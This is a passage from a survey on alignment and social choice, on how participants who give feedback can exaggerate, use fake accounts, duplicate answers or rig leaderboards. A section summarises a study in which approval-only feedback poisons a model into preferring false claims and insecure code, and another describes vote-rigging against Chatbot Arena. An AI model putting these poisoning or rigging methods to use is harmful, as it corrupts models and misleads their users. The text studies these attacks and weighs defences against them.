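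A similar lie works against the rule that helps the worst-off group. In the three-answer example, the forty can claim that A and C are worthless to them. If the developer must pick one answer, the rule then selects B, because B leaves the worse-off group with 0.1 instead of 0.

The damage can be much greater. Suppose 99 participants each value one answer at about 1, and the hundredth gets nothing from it. A second answer, which has numbered headings, is worth 0.01 to the hundredth participant and nothing to anyone else. Nobody cares about the headings, but the hundredth participant pretends to care about them and nothing else, as strongly as the method allows. If the limit is 99, this one false report can outweigh the 99 honest ones and reduce the average benefit from about 0.99 to almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a general version of this for a published method called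 Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each participant's values separately and maximises a cautious estimate of their average.

A participant who only compares answers can still exaggerate how strongly they feel by choosing the answer with headings every time, because perfect consistency implies strong feeling under the Bradley–Terry formula. But the example depends on a very wide range of allowed ratings. With ratings from 0 to 1, one person can change an answer's total by at most 1, so a dishonest individual can change the result only when it is already close.

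### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Their proof turns an election into a training problem. Each option becomes an answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a participant who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so Gibbard's theorems apply to it.

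Suppose 100 participants each have a different favourite answer but share the same second choice, which they value almost as highly. Giving everyone the second choice yields an average value of almost 1. Random dictatorship picks one participant's favourite, which satisfies one person in a hundred and yields about 0.01. Adding a vote between two fixed answers doesn't help much, because when there are many possible answers, those two will rarely include the shared second choice. More data wouldn't help either, because the proof applies even when the developer knows everyone's reported values exactly.

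Real disagreements may be far milder. In the three-answer example, random dictatorship achieves 0.42 out of a possible 0.64, or about two-thirds. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, comparing each policy with choosing at random between two answers. Random dictatorship has no worst-case guarantee on this measure, and it does particularly badly when a small group feels strongly and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. That pattern did not arise in the four datasets, where the method lost only a limited share of the achievable benefit. In the chatbot data, random dictatorship left some participants worse off than a random choice would have, but so did ordinary RLHF and a policy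 that maximised average benefit.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also identify a case in which a developer can use rules other than random dictatorship without encouraging participants to lie. In this case, every prompt has exactly two possible answers, and participants' values are weighted sums of fixed features. The developer can then hold a separate vote on each prompt, and nobody gains by voting for the answer they like less, as long as an extra vote for an answer never reduces its chance of appearing. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply because each participant's benefits from different prompts add up, which rules out some rankings of the overall results.

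Even pooled RLHF is strategyproof in an idealised version of this case, where participants never hesitate and the training prompts match those the model later receives. This is consistent with the earlier Borda example, where the forty gained because moving C above B also helped C against A. With only two answers, there is no third to affect.

People can exaggerate again by hiding their hesitation. When β was 5 in the previous section, C beat A by 61% to 39%. If the sixty who prefer A chose it every time, A would win by 61% to 39%. Calling this a lie would be harsh, since their preference is real, but their choices would no longer show how weak it is.

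### Replacing the average with a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a participant's recorded choices most likely.) The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each participant's weights from their own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced those comparisons.
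3. For each feature, take the median of the participants' weights instead of the average, allowing for the whole range of plausible values.
4. Choose the policy with the best result under the least favourable of these medians.

The median resists exaggeration because it depends on the order of the weights. If most participants want more detail, one who already wants it cannot change the median's direction by claiming to want it ten times as much. If most want less detail, the same claim still leaves that participant on the losing side. (Developers use medians against fake participants for similar reasons.)

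This argument works only if the developer can set each feature independently, meaning that the average feature values policies can achieve form a box. The best policy then turns each feature up or down according to the sign of its median weight, and lying about one feature can't affect another. Real answers often break this condition. For example, an answer can hardly be both very short and full of detail. The three-answer example also breaks it if describing the answers takes two features, because the mixtures of three points form a triangle.

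Even with a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can push a median across zero and give a participant a reason to lie. The bound on the gain from lying is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each participant provides, so quadrupling n halves the bound. The comparisons also have to cover the whole range of behaviour the trained model could adopt, whereas ordinary RLHF guarantees need good coverage only of the best policy.

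If everyone is honest, the shortfall in average benefit is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where d is the number of features. The formula leaves out logarithms and the coverage factor that multiplies the second term. The first term falls as more people take part, but the second rises, so doubling the number of participants means collecting four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term steady. Users of Chatbot Arena averaged fewer than three votes each, which is nowhere near enough to estimate anyone's weights separately.

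The bigger problem is that the first term relies on the median approaching the average as the number of participants grows, which need not happen when opinion is lopsided. Suppose the only choice is between A and C. The sixty prefer A by 0.1 and the forty prefer C by 0.7, so the median favours A by 0.1 while the average favours C by 0.22. Recruiting a million people in the same proportions would leave both figures unchanged. The median makes exaggeration pointless by ignoring how strongly people feel, but C wins on the average because the forty feel more strongly. The median therefore suits populations whose opinions are spread evenly around the average better than those in which a mild majority faces a strongly affected minority.

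A developer could also accept some dishonesty but limit its effect. Kim and colleagues do this by capping how often a group can make its favourite answer appear.

### Charging people for their influence

Economists often deal with dishonest reports by making payments depend on what people report. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several paying clients, such as hospitals with different specialities, that share one model. Each client reports its size and a reward model representing its preferences. The developer then trains the shared model to maximise the clients' total reported value, minus the usual training penalty.

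Without payments, the clients usually have a reason to lie. Sun and colleagues prove that, whatever the other clients report, a client gains by understating the value of its least favourite answer if it sees some value in every answer and likes some more than others. In experiments with trained language models, they also found cases where a client gained by lying.

Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each client for the loss that its participation causes the others. In the three-answer example, suppose the sixty and the forty are two clients and value is measured in money. If both are honest, C wins. Without the forty, A would win, which is worth 42 in total to the sixty. C is worth only 36 to them, so the forty pay the difference of 6. The table shows what happens when one client exaggerates and the other stays honest, leaving out the training penalty.

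| Client | Result | True value to client | Charge | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty, honest | C | 28 | 6 | 22 |
| Forty, exaggerating | B | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Sixty, honest | C | 36 | 8 | 28 |
| Sixty, exaggerating | A | 42 | 36 | 6 |

A client can still change the winner by exaggerating, but it has to pay for the harm this does to the other client and ends up worse off. Each client does best by reporting its preferences honestly, whatever the other does. Sun and colleagues also show that honest reporting remains approximately optimal when the developer measures the clients' preferences with small errors.

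This is a sensible arrangement for hospitals that already share a bill. It would be a poor way to consult the public, because people would have to pay for their views to count, and what they would pay would depend on their wealth as well as how much they cared. A disabled user who needs the model to behave differently might be charged for inconveniencing everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their method to work without payments partly because they think payments are often impractical.

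### Paying people for honest answers

Developers can also pay participants instead of charging them. Rawat points to methods that pay people for truthful subjective reports when there is no correct answer to check. The simplest, *output agreement*, pays two participants when their answers match. This may discourage random clicking, but it rewards people for guessing the common view. A minority member choosing between A and B would match a random partner 61% of the time by saying A but only 39% by saying B.

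*Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, is designed to avoid this bias towards common views. Participants give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. The method gives higher rewards for answers that are more common than people predicted, so an unpopular view can earn a reward if people underestimated its support. It requires more work from participants than a single click, and it depends on how they form their predictions.

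Both methods suit hired raters better than the public. A small bonus can persuade a rater who cares only about their fee to pay attention and answer honestly. Someone who strongly wants the model to take their side may prefer influence to the bonus. Developers can also give contractors performance tests and trick questions with known answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes contracts and such checks as infeasible for ordinary, anonymous users. Questions with known answers would in any case be better at detecting carelessness than at detecting exaggerated opinions.

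### How often do people misstate their preferences?

People adjust their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and asked 750 people to use it. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations afterwards, and gave participants different descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. Those told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure, which makes it unlikely that participants were only trying to please the researchers.

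In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they deliberately tried to influence algorithms in everyday life. Some ignored songs or videos they liked, to avoid getting too many similar ones. But these users were shaping their own recommendations, and more likes may have helped the algorithm learn what they enjoyed. Someone rating a chatbot that everybody uses has a different motive and is usually much less likely to notice any result.

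Five other experiments come closer to training a shared model. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Some participants believed that their decisions would teach an AI to play. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, these participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share even when it cost them money. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6. The change persisted after the researchers told participants that they were no longer training the AI.

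These people may have been sincere about how they thought an AI should behave, so the experiments don't measure lying. But they show that some people will give up a few dollars to influence a model, which is a reason to doubt that small bonuses would keep a committed participant honest.

Neither study involved people comparing or rating a chatbot's answers, and direct evidence of how often raters misstate their preferences to influence a model seems to be lacking. The theorems describe the worst case. One participant among a thousand has little chance of changing the outcome, and someone who wants to manipulate a Borda count also needs a good idea of how others will vote. Exaggerating a rating takes much less knowledge, because a participant only has to rate their favourite as high as possible and everything else as low as possible. A developer can't distinguish that from a sincere strong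 opinion.

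## How much can fake or coordinated participants change the result?

In the previous section, each participant had one ballot and could gain only by filling it in dishonestly. On an open website, the same person may be able to vote again from a second account, which is called *false-name manipulation*. *Fake participants*, or Sybils, are these extra accounts and any accounts run by someone with no right to take part.

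*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) distinguishes two levels of protection. Under a *false-name-proof* rule, nobody gains by submitting extra copies of their own ballot. This is the simplest trick, since it only requires refreshing a webpage and making the same choice again. Under a *strongly* false-name-proof rule, nobody gains even if their extra accounts submit different ballots.

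People can also organise honestly. Suppose an association of blind users asks its members to join an open survey and support a principle about screen readers. The members are separate people with a right to vote, and they may all mean what they say. Their campaign could still give them more influence than their share of the population, which is a reason to recruit participants at random rather than delete votes. *Coordinated participants* are real people who agree to submit the same judgements in order to move the result. They are a harder case when some of them don't hold the view they express.

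The ballots alone don't show whether accounts are fake, because 21 fake accounts that rank the answers B, C, A produce the same data as 21 new participants who sincerely agree with the minority.

### Installing B in the three-answer example

Suppose someone wants the model to give B and adds fakes to the 100 honest participants.

| Rule | Result without fakes | Fakes added | Result with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
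| Majority vote or Nash learning | A | 21 | B |
| Borda count, or RLHF without a training penalty | A | 21 | B |
| Averaged ratings | C | 23 | B |
| Worst-off group, one answer | C | 1 | B |
| Random dictatorship | B 40% of the time | 21 | B 50.4% of the time |
| Kim and colleagues' proportional rule | B 29% of the time | 21 | B 38% of the time |

Among the honest participants, B loses to both other answers by 60 to 40, so 20 fake participants would produce a tie and 21 would make B the majority winner. Under the Borda count, 21 are also enough if they copy the minority's ranking, which gives B 122 points, C 121 and A 120. If the honest participants had split 51 to 49, three fake participants would have been enough.

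A training penalty reduces the effect of these fakes. If the starting policy gives the three answers equal probability, 21 fakes raise the probability of B from under 1% to about 37% when β is 0.1, and from 25% to 34% when β is 1.

Under averaged ratings, C leads B by 64 points to 42, and the number of fakes needed to reverse this depends on how extreme their ratings are. A fake that rates B at 1 and the others at 0 narrows the gap by a full point, so 23 would put B ahead of C. A fake that copies the minority's true ratings narrows it by only 0.2 points, so an attacker would need 111.

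Under the worst-off rule, a single fake account can falsely claim that A and C are worthless to it, as the forty did in the previous section. If the developer treats that account as a group, the rule again picks B. If the policy can mix answers, the fake account raises B from 0% to about 43%, and the value to both real groups falls from 0.61 to 0.43, even though B is the forty's favourite. A developer who sorts participants into only two groups would probably place the account with the forty, where it would change little. The risk is greater if participants can declare their own group or if the developer looks for very small groups.

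Random dictatorship has no such tipping point. Each fake participant slightly raises B's chance of winning, and raising it to 90% would take 500 fakes. But even the first fake helps B, whereas under majority voting the first 19 have no effect.

Under most of these rules, the number of fake participants the attacker needs grows with the size of the panel. With 1,000 participants in the same proportions, the attacker would need 201 fakes under majority voting and 221 under averaged ratings, but still only one under the worst-off rule.

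Polis's group-aware score has a similar weakness, because a rule that lets small groups block what they dislike gives the same power to a small group of fake participants. Answer C scored 0.96 when everyone agreed with it. If 20 fakes disagree with it and Polis places them in the majority's group, the score falls to about 0.73. If the fakes vote alike on enough other statements for Polis to treat them as a third group, the score falls to 0.04.

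### Splitting a quadratic-voting budget

A person with several accounts can avoid the rising price of votes under quadratic voting. Casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits, so one account with 100 credits can buy 10 votes. If the same person spreads the 100 credits over 100 accounts, each account can buy one vote, for a total of 100. In general, dividing c credits equally among m accounts buys √(cm) votes instead of √c. The gain is larger if every new account receives its own budget, because 100 accounts with 100 credits each can cast 1,000 votes.

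In the earlier example, participants had 50 credits each and C beat A by 280 votes to 60. Thirty-two fake accounts that each cast seven votes for A would make A win by 284 votes to 280.

Real people can obtain part of this advantage by cooperating. Suppose one participant cares only about the choice between A and C, and another only about the choice between D and E. Acting alone, each casts seven votes on their own issue. If they agree to cast five votes each on both issues, at 25 credits per issue, each issue gets ten votes. Neither has a second account, so checking identities would not prevent the trade.

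### How little a false-name-proof rule can do

Bonifacio and Fioravanti show why fakes are hard to rule out. Suppose a participant has voted and a second, identical ballot arrives. If the result improves for people with that ranking, the first participant has a reason to create a fake. If it gets worse for them, a second real person with the same ranking would have done better not to vote. A rule that avoids both problems must leave the result unchanged, so it can depend on which rankings people submit but not on how many people submit each one.

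Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule without an element of chance can be false-name-proof, never penalise people for taking part, and treat all options alike. With only two options, a non-random rule that meets the first two conditions has to treat a 60–40 split the same as a 40–60 split, so it can't pick a winner without favouring one option in advance.

Adding chance to a voting rule helps very little. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every rule that treats options alike, never rewards abstaining and is strongly false-name-proof. With some fixed probability, each of these rules picks an option at random, regardless of the ballots. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every ballot ranks the same one higher, that option wins. If not, a coin flip chooses between the two.

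In the three-answer example, the participants disagree about every pair of answers, so each answer appears a third of the time. The frequencies would be the same if only one person in a million disagreed with the rest. The average value is 0.49, higher than the 0.42 that pooled RLHF achieves, but only because C happens to be a good answer.

The ballots only exclude options that everybody ranks below another, and one participant can undo even this protection. If someone adds a fourth answer that is gibberish and all participants rank it last, a rule that always starts by drawing a pair will never choose it. If one participant ranks it first instead, its probability rises to a quarter. By the theorem, a second account for that participant would not raise it further.

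Resistance to fakes is a stricter requirement than resistance to lies. Bu (2013) proved that, when people are never indifferent between options, every strongly false-name-proof rule is also strategyproof. The reverse is not true, as random dictatorship shows. It picks the favourite option on one randomly drawn ballot, so nobody has a reason to lie about their favourite, but casting a second ballot nearly doubles a person's chance of being drawn.

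Designers have slightly more options when participants choose a set of items, such as the principles in a constitution. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó for cases where a person's opinion of one item doesn't depend on which others are included. If any combination must be possible, the only rules that resist both lies and fake participants adopt an item either when at least one person supports it or only when everybody does. Anthropic's public constitution would have had to either accept nearly every statement or let any one of 1,002 people veto a statement. Even these options disappear if people may want either of two principles but not both, at least for rules that treat principles alike and ask only for each person's favourite combination.

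### When extra accounts cost something

These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, supposed instead that the first vote is free and every further one costs c, measured as a fraction of what it is worth to a voter to get their favourite. For two options that both have some votes, the best false-name-proof rule chooses the leading one with probability

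$$\min\{1,\ \tfrac12+c\times\text{lead}\}.$$

Each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by at most c, the cost of casting that vote, so the expected benefit never exceeds the cost. If A leads B by 60 votes to 40, A is certain to win when c is at least 0.025. In large electorates, the lead usually exceeds what is needed to guarantee a win, so the chance of choosing the majority's option approaches 100%.

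This result fails if people share the cost of fakes. Two people who want the same outcome can each pay half the price of a fake, and both benefit from it. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such groups. With c at 0.15 and votes of 60 to 40 for A, it chooses A only 56% of the time. With 600 to 400, it still chooses A 56% of the time, because the larger side also has more people to split the cost.

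The cost also has to be large compared with what the attacker could gain. If an extra account costs a dollar and the result is worth $10,000 to the attacker, c is 0.0001. The rule for individuals would then have to choose A with a probability of only 50.2% when A leads by 20 votes. A developer setting such a rule would need to know how much the result is worth to the participant who values it most, and it may be worth a lot to a company with a commercial interest in the model's answers.

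### Flooding the pool with answers

An attacker who can't add voters may be able to add answers. In an earlier section, adding two slightly worse versions of B made B win a Borda count. Near-duplicates can also change the winner when nobody can tell them apart.

In the earlier election with 23 voters, the Borda count gave R 25 points, Q 24 and P 20. Suppose someone adds a copy of Q, and the voters split evenly on which version they rank higher. Each version then gets 35.5 points, ahead of R with 35 and P with 32. The copy adds 11.5 points to Q's score but only 10 to R's.

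In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) extend this idea to reward models. They call a training method *robust to approximate clones* if the change in scores from adding a near-copy of an existing answer shrinks towards zero as the copy gets closer to the original. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust in this sense.

Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others. Imagine all possible answers as points on a map. The weight w(x) is the share of the map that lies closer to x than to any other answer in the pool. If p(x, y) is again the share of people who prefer x to y, the method chooses scores that minimise

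$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x,y)\,\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big),$$

plus a small penalty on large scores. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the original and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. If P, Q and R each start with a third, the two versions of Q have a sixth each and R wins again.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The ordinary reward model scored romantic descriptions highest at first, but scored descriptions of art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted model's scores barely changed. The researchers designed this example to show the problem, and they note that it doesn't show how often near-duplicates occur in real training data.

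The guarantee requires a map on which people value neighbouring answers almost equally, but adding the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning while leaving most of its text unchanged. It also requires people to choose almost evenly between near-copies. If everyone always preferred the original B to its copies, the weighted method would still rank A first with two copies of B, but would rank B first with five.

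### Corrupting a model through user feedback

In an election, a few bad ballots among thousands rarely change the result unless it is close. Training data can be more vulnerable, because people give feedback on many subjects and few may have judged the one an attacker targets.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with no special access, who can write prompts and approve or disapprove of the model's answers but can't edit them. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to produce a false statement, then approves the answers that contain it. The researchers mixed this feedback with ordinary preference data and used it to train a small open model, Zephyr-7B, with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from approvals and disapprovals of single answers.

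After training on a set of 2,000 examples, 200 of them corrupted, the model chose a false statement about an imaginary animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate reached 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

The number of corrupted examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 corrupted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were none. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the corrupted examples all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other matters and doesn't counteract them. A minority topic may be vulnerable to manipulation for the same reason. If only three honest participants have judged a prompt,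 and two prefer A to B, two fake participants can reverse the majority.

The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. At the standard amount of corrupted data, it reverted to what it had learned before and did not repeat the false news or the claims about the animal. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 examples corrupted, 16% of answers contained false content. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after only 200 corrupted examples. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new "fact".

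They also inserted corrupted examples directly into the training data, as someone inside the process could. With 200 corrupted examples out of 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Controlling the wording of the data evidently gives an attacker far more influence than controlling a thumbs-up button.

With DPO as the training method, the reported success rate was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The paper describes this as comparable to its main result, which seems generous, but it does show that the weakness isn't confined to one method. The experiments used models with seven billion parameters and a simulated training process, so they can't show how well a commercial developer's safeguards would work. They are good evidence that a large volume of honest feedback doesn't, by itself,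 make a small amount of dishonest feedback harmless.

### Rigging the Chatbot Arena ranking

Chatbot Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, as reward models do, but it scores whole models instead of answers. It hides the models' names until after the vote, which is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes, and losing the same number at random would usually leave the top model unchanged. The ranking was fragile even without an attack because the leading models' scores were so close.

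Two other teams simulated deliberate rigging using past votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy, even though the models' names were hidden. The attacker then votes only when that model appears, which is rare, so the attack takes many more conversations than votes.

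| Change in rank | Votes needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to first | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The model in second place already had about 20,000 votes, so the 696 equalled about 3.5% of its total. The simulations assumed that the site had no working protection against automated accounts, although it had some.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient approach. The Bradley–Terry formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the target's rank, for instance by lowering the score of the model just above it. This means an attacker can use every conversation. They added 20,000 rigged votes to about 1.7 million past ones, an increase of roughly 1.2%. This raised the target by about ten places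 on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target's own contests. A further 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by about one place.

That result came from an idealised test in which the attacker knew which models were competing. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models whose names were hidden, the average gain was three to five places, depending on whether the attacker could see past votes.

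A false ranking misleads customers and may influence developers, but it does not directly change how any model behaves. Close contests also matter less on a leaderboard, because two models with nearly equal scores may be about equally good. In the earlier near tie between A and B, by contrast, changing the winner gives one group its least favourite answer instead of its favourite.

### Has anyone attacked a public-input exercise?

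All these attacks were experiments. Hillel and colleagues trained their own copies of open models, and both teams that tested vote rigging kept their votes off the live site. Chatbot Arena stated in the January 2025 paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. There appears to be no documented case of fake or coordinated participants changing the result of a public-input exercise such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

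This is only weak reassurance. Anthropic recruited participants through a survey company, so an outsider couldn't sign up a hundred times, and both companies kept the final decision, so an attacker had little to gain. A vote that was open to everyone and binding on the developer would be a more attractive target. Successful fake participants might also go unnoticed, because a language model can now write a different, plausible reason for each one.

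## Which defences work, and what do they cost sincere minorities?

Suppose a developer receives 100 ballots on the three answers. Sixty rank them A, C, B and 40 rank them B, C, A. The 40 ballots for B may come from 40 sincere participants, or from 19 sincere participants and 21 fake ones that someone added to copy them. If B should appear in proportion to its real support, it should make up 40% of the output in the first case, but only 24% (19 of 79 real participants) in the second.

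If fake ballots copy real ones exactly, no combining rule that uses only the ballots and treats them all alike can give the right result in both cases. The ballots are the same in each case, so the result must be the same too. If the rule gives B 40%, the attacker gains 16 percentage points in the case with fakes. If it gives B 24%, forty sincere people lose 16 points in the case without them. Any figure in between splits the error between the two cases.

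Developers can do little to stop people from copying a sincere ballot, since a ranking takes seconds to imitate. Most people would also want to keep the principle of treating ballots alike, and An and Du describe neural networks, mainly for auctions, whose structure guarantees it. A defence therefore has to either use other information, such as how the developer found the participants or how they have voted before, or limit what any bloc of a given size can gain. That limit applies equally to a sincere bloc of the same size.

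### Inviting participants at random

A panel chosen by lottery is hard to pack with fake participants. Suppose a website has 10,000 registered users, split 60 to 40 like the groups in the example. If 100 typical users answer an open poll, 21 fake accounts can make B win. If the developer instead invites 100 accounts at random and ignores everyone else, 21 fake accounts will get an average of 0.2 places on the panel. The attacker would need about 2,000 fake accounts to give B an even chance of winning.

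If a fifth of the registered accounts are fake, though, about a fifth of a panel chosen by lottery will be too. The panel should be drawn from a list that is hard to join twice, such as a register of postal addresses.

Sites that want to let anyone rate content can check the result against ratings from a sample of users. On the social network X, Community Notes lets users write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate whether other users' notes are helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that X has added. Anyone can still rate any note, but X also asks some users for ratings and calculates a second score from those alone. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note.

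By the paper's estimate, pushing a vulnerable note through without such a filter takes about ten accounts and costs $30.50. If X sampled 1% of users, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000. These figures are calculated rather than based on attacks the filter stopped. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI.

A lottery involves only a modest loss of privacy, because organisers need contact details but can store them apart from the ballots. The lottery also shuts out everyone who isn't drawn, which matters most for small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population has a 13% chance of getting no member on a panel of 100. X's filter could also block a sincere campaign, such as the one by blind users in the previous section, because the campaign could pull the overall score away from the sampled one as an attack would.

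### Checking identities

X requires raters to verify a phone number from a trusted carrier. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also need an account that has been active for at least six months, with no recent violations of X's rules. Selvam and colleagues estimate that a phone number costs about $3 a month, which is nearly the whole cost of the attack above. The 21 fakes that install B would therefore cost about $63 for a month, enough to deter a prankster but hardly a well-funded company. The researchers acknowledge that stricter checks, which raise the price, also exclude legitimate contributors.

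The effect on a minority depends on who fails the check. Suppose 95% of the sixty people in the majority pass but only 70% of the forty in the minority do, perhaps because more of them share a phone or have recently moved to another country. That leaves 57 and 28 participants, so the minority's share falls from 40% to 33%. This happens without any attack, and nobody could tell from the ballots that people are missing.

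*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that reveals less. A *personhood credential* is a digital credential that lets people show an online service that they are human without giving it any personal information. An issuer checks the person once and gives them the credential. The person then proves to a website that they hold one by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. For a vote, the issuer must also limit each person to one credential, and the website must be able to detect when someone uses it twice.

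The website receives no information about the person, but the issuer may collect a great deal. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on credential design, describes a system that identifies people by the pattern of the iris. People have to trust such an issuer with a measurement they can't change if it leaks. An issuer that requires a passport instead excludes people without papers. Several competing issuers would give people a choice, but someone could then collect a credential from each and vote several times unless the issuers compared records. Credentials also don't protect against coordinated participants or people who rent theirs out.

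### Counting people instead of clicks

In pooled RLHF, someone who supplies 20 comparisons has 20 times the influence of someone who supplies one. If ten of the sixty supplied 20 each and everyone else supplied one, the forty would provide 14% of the data instead of 40%. Giving each person the same total weight would restore their share to 40%.

Activity on open platforms is at least this uneven. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the 184 million ratings on Community Notes, and that the most active raters were also the most politically polarised. When they reran X's published code without some of these raters, they found that a few dozen people often determined whether a note appeared. Selvam and colleagues report that X itself recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires more ratings if the score is then too low.

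Giving participants equal weight excludes nobody and requires only an anonymous identifier for each of them. But it works only if each person has only one account. Otherwise, an attacker can spread 20 comparisons over 20 accounts. Equal weighting can also hurt a community that relies on a few dedicated members. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that notes in Greek on X receive a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. If X gave less weight to the busiest Greek raters, fewer of these notes might reach the public.

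Developers can also check when ballots arrive and from where. If twenty-one accounts register within an hour, share a network address and judge the same prompt, they are worth investigating. But a school class could produce the same pattern, as could members of an association who have just read its newsletter. These checks also require developers to keep logs that could identify people. A strict filter may flag more sincere participants than attackers, because a careful attacker can spread accounts over several weeks, while sincere participants have no reason to disguise themselves. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens.

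### Trimming extreme ratings

A developer who cannot tell which participants are fake can still limit how far their ratings move the result. The median, discussed earlier as a defence against exaggeration, does this most strictly. In the three-answer example, the median ratings are 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C. These are the majority's ratings, so A wins, just as it would if the forty had not taken part.

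Trimming is milder. For each answer separately, the developer discards the highest 20% and the lowest 20% of the ratings, then averages the rest.

| Participants | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40, all honest | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.63 | C |
| 60 and 40, minority exaggerates | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 | A |
| 80 and 20, all honest | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | A |

If the 60 majority and 40 minority participants are all honest, trimming leaves 40 majority ratings and 20 minority ratings of each answer, and C still wins. If the forty exaggerate by rating B at 1 and the others at 0, A wins, whereas B won when the developer averaged all the ratings. The forty value A at 0, so they now do better by being honest. The sixty can still gain by exaggerating. Trimming also offers some protection against fake participants, since an attacker who wants B to win needs 33 of them instead of 23.

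Trimming harms sincere minorities when they are smaller. With 80 and 20 honest participants, the ordinary averages are 0.62 for C and 0.56 for A, so C would win. But the lowest 20% of ratings for A are the minority's zeros, and the highest 20% for C are the minority's 0.7s. Trimming discards all of them and leaves only the majority's ratings, so A wins instead. Any trim large enough to remove extreme ratings from twenty fake participants will also remove the same ratings from twenty sincere ones.

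### Training on partly corrupted comparisons

A comparison has no extremes to cut off, so developers who collect comparisons need a different method. Kleine Buening et al. mention several that assume an attacker has corrupted a fraction of the data. Bukharin et al. and Cheng et al. consider attackers who reverse some of the recorded choices, while Mandal et al. also allow them to alter the answers being compared.

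A standard approach in statistics gives each comparison its own correction δ and charges for using it. If xᵢ is the preferred answer in comparison i and yᵢ the rejected one, training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(x_i)-r(y_i)+\delta_i\big)+\lambda\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

Most corrections stay at zero. When a comparison contradicts the others, the method gives it a correction that accounts for part of the contradiction and reduces that comparison's effect on the scores. A smaller λ makes the method apply these corrections more readily.

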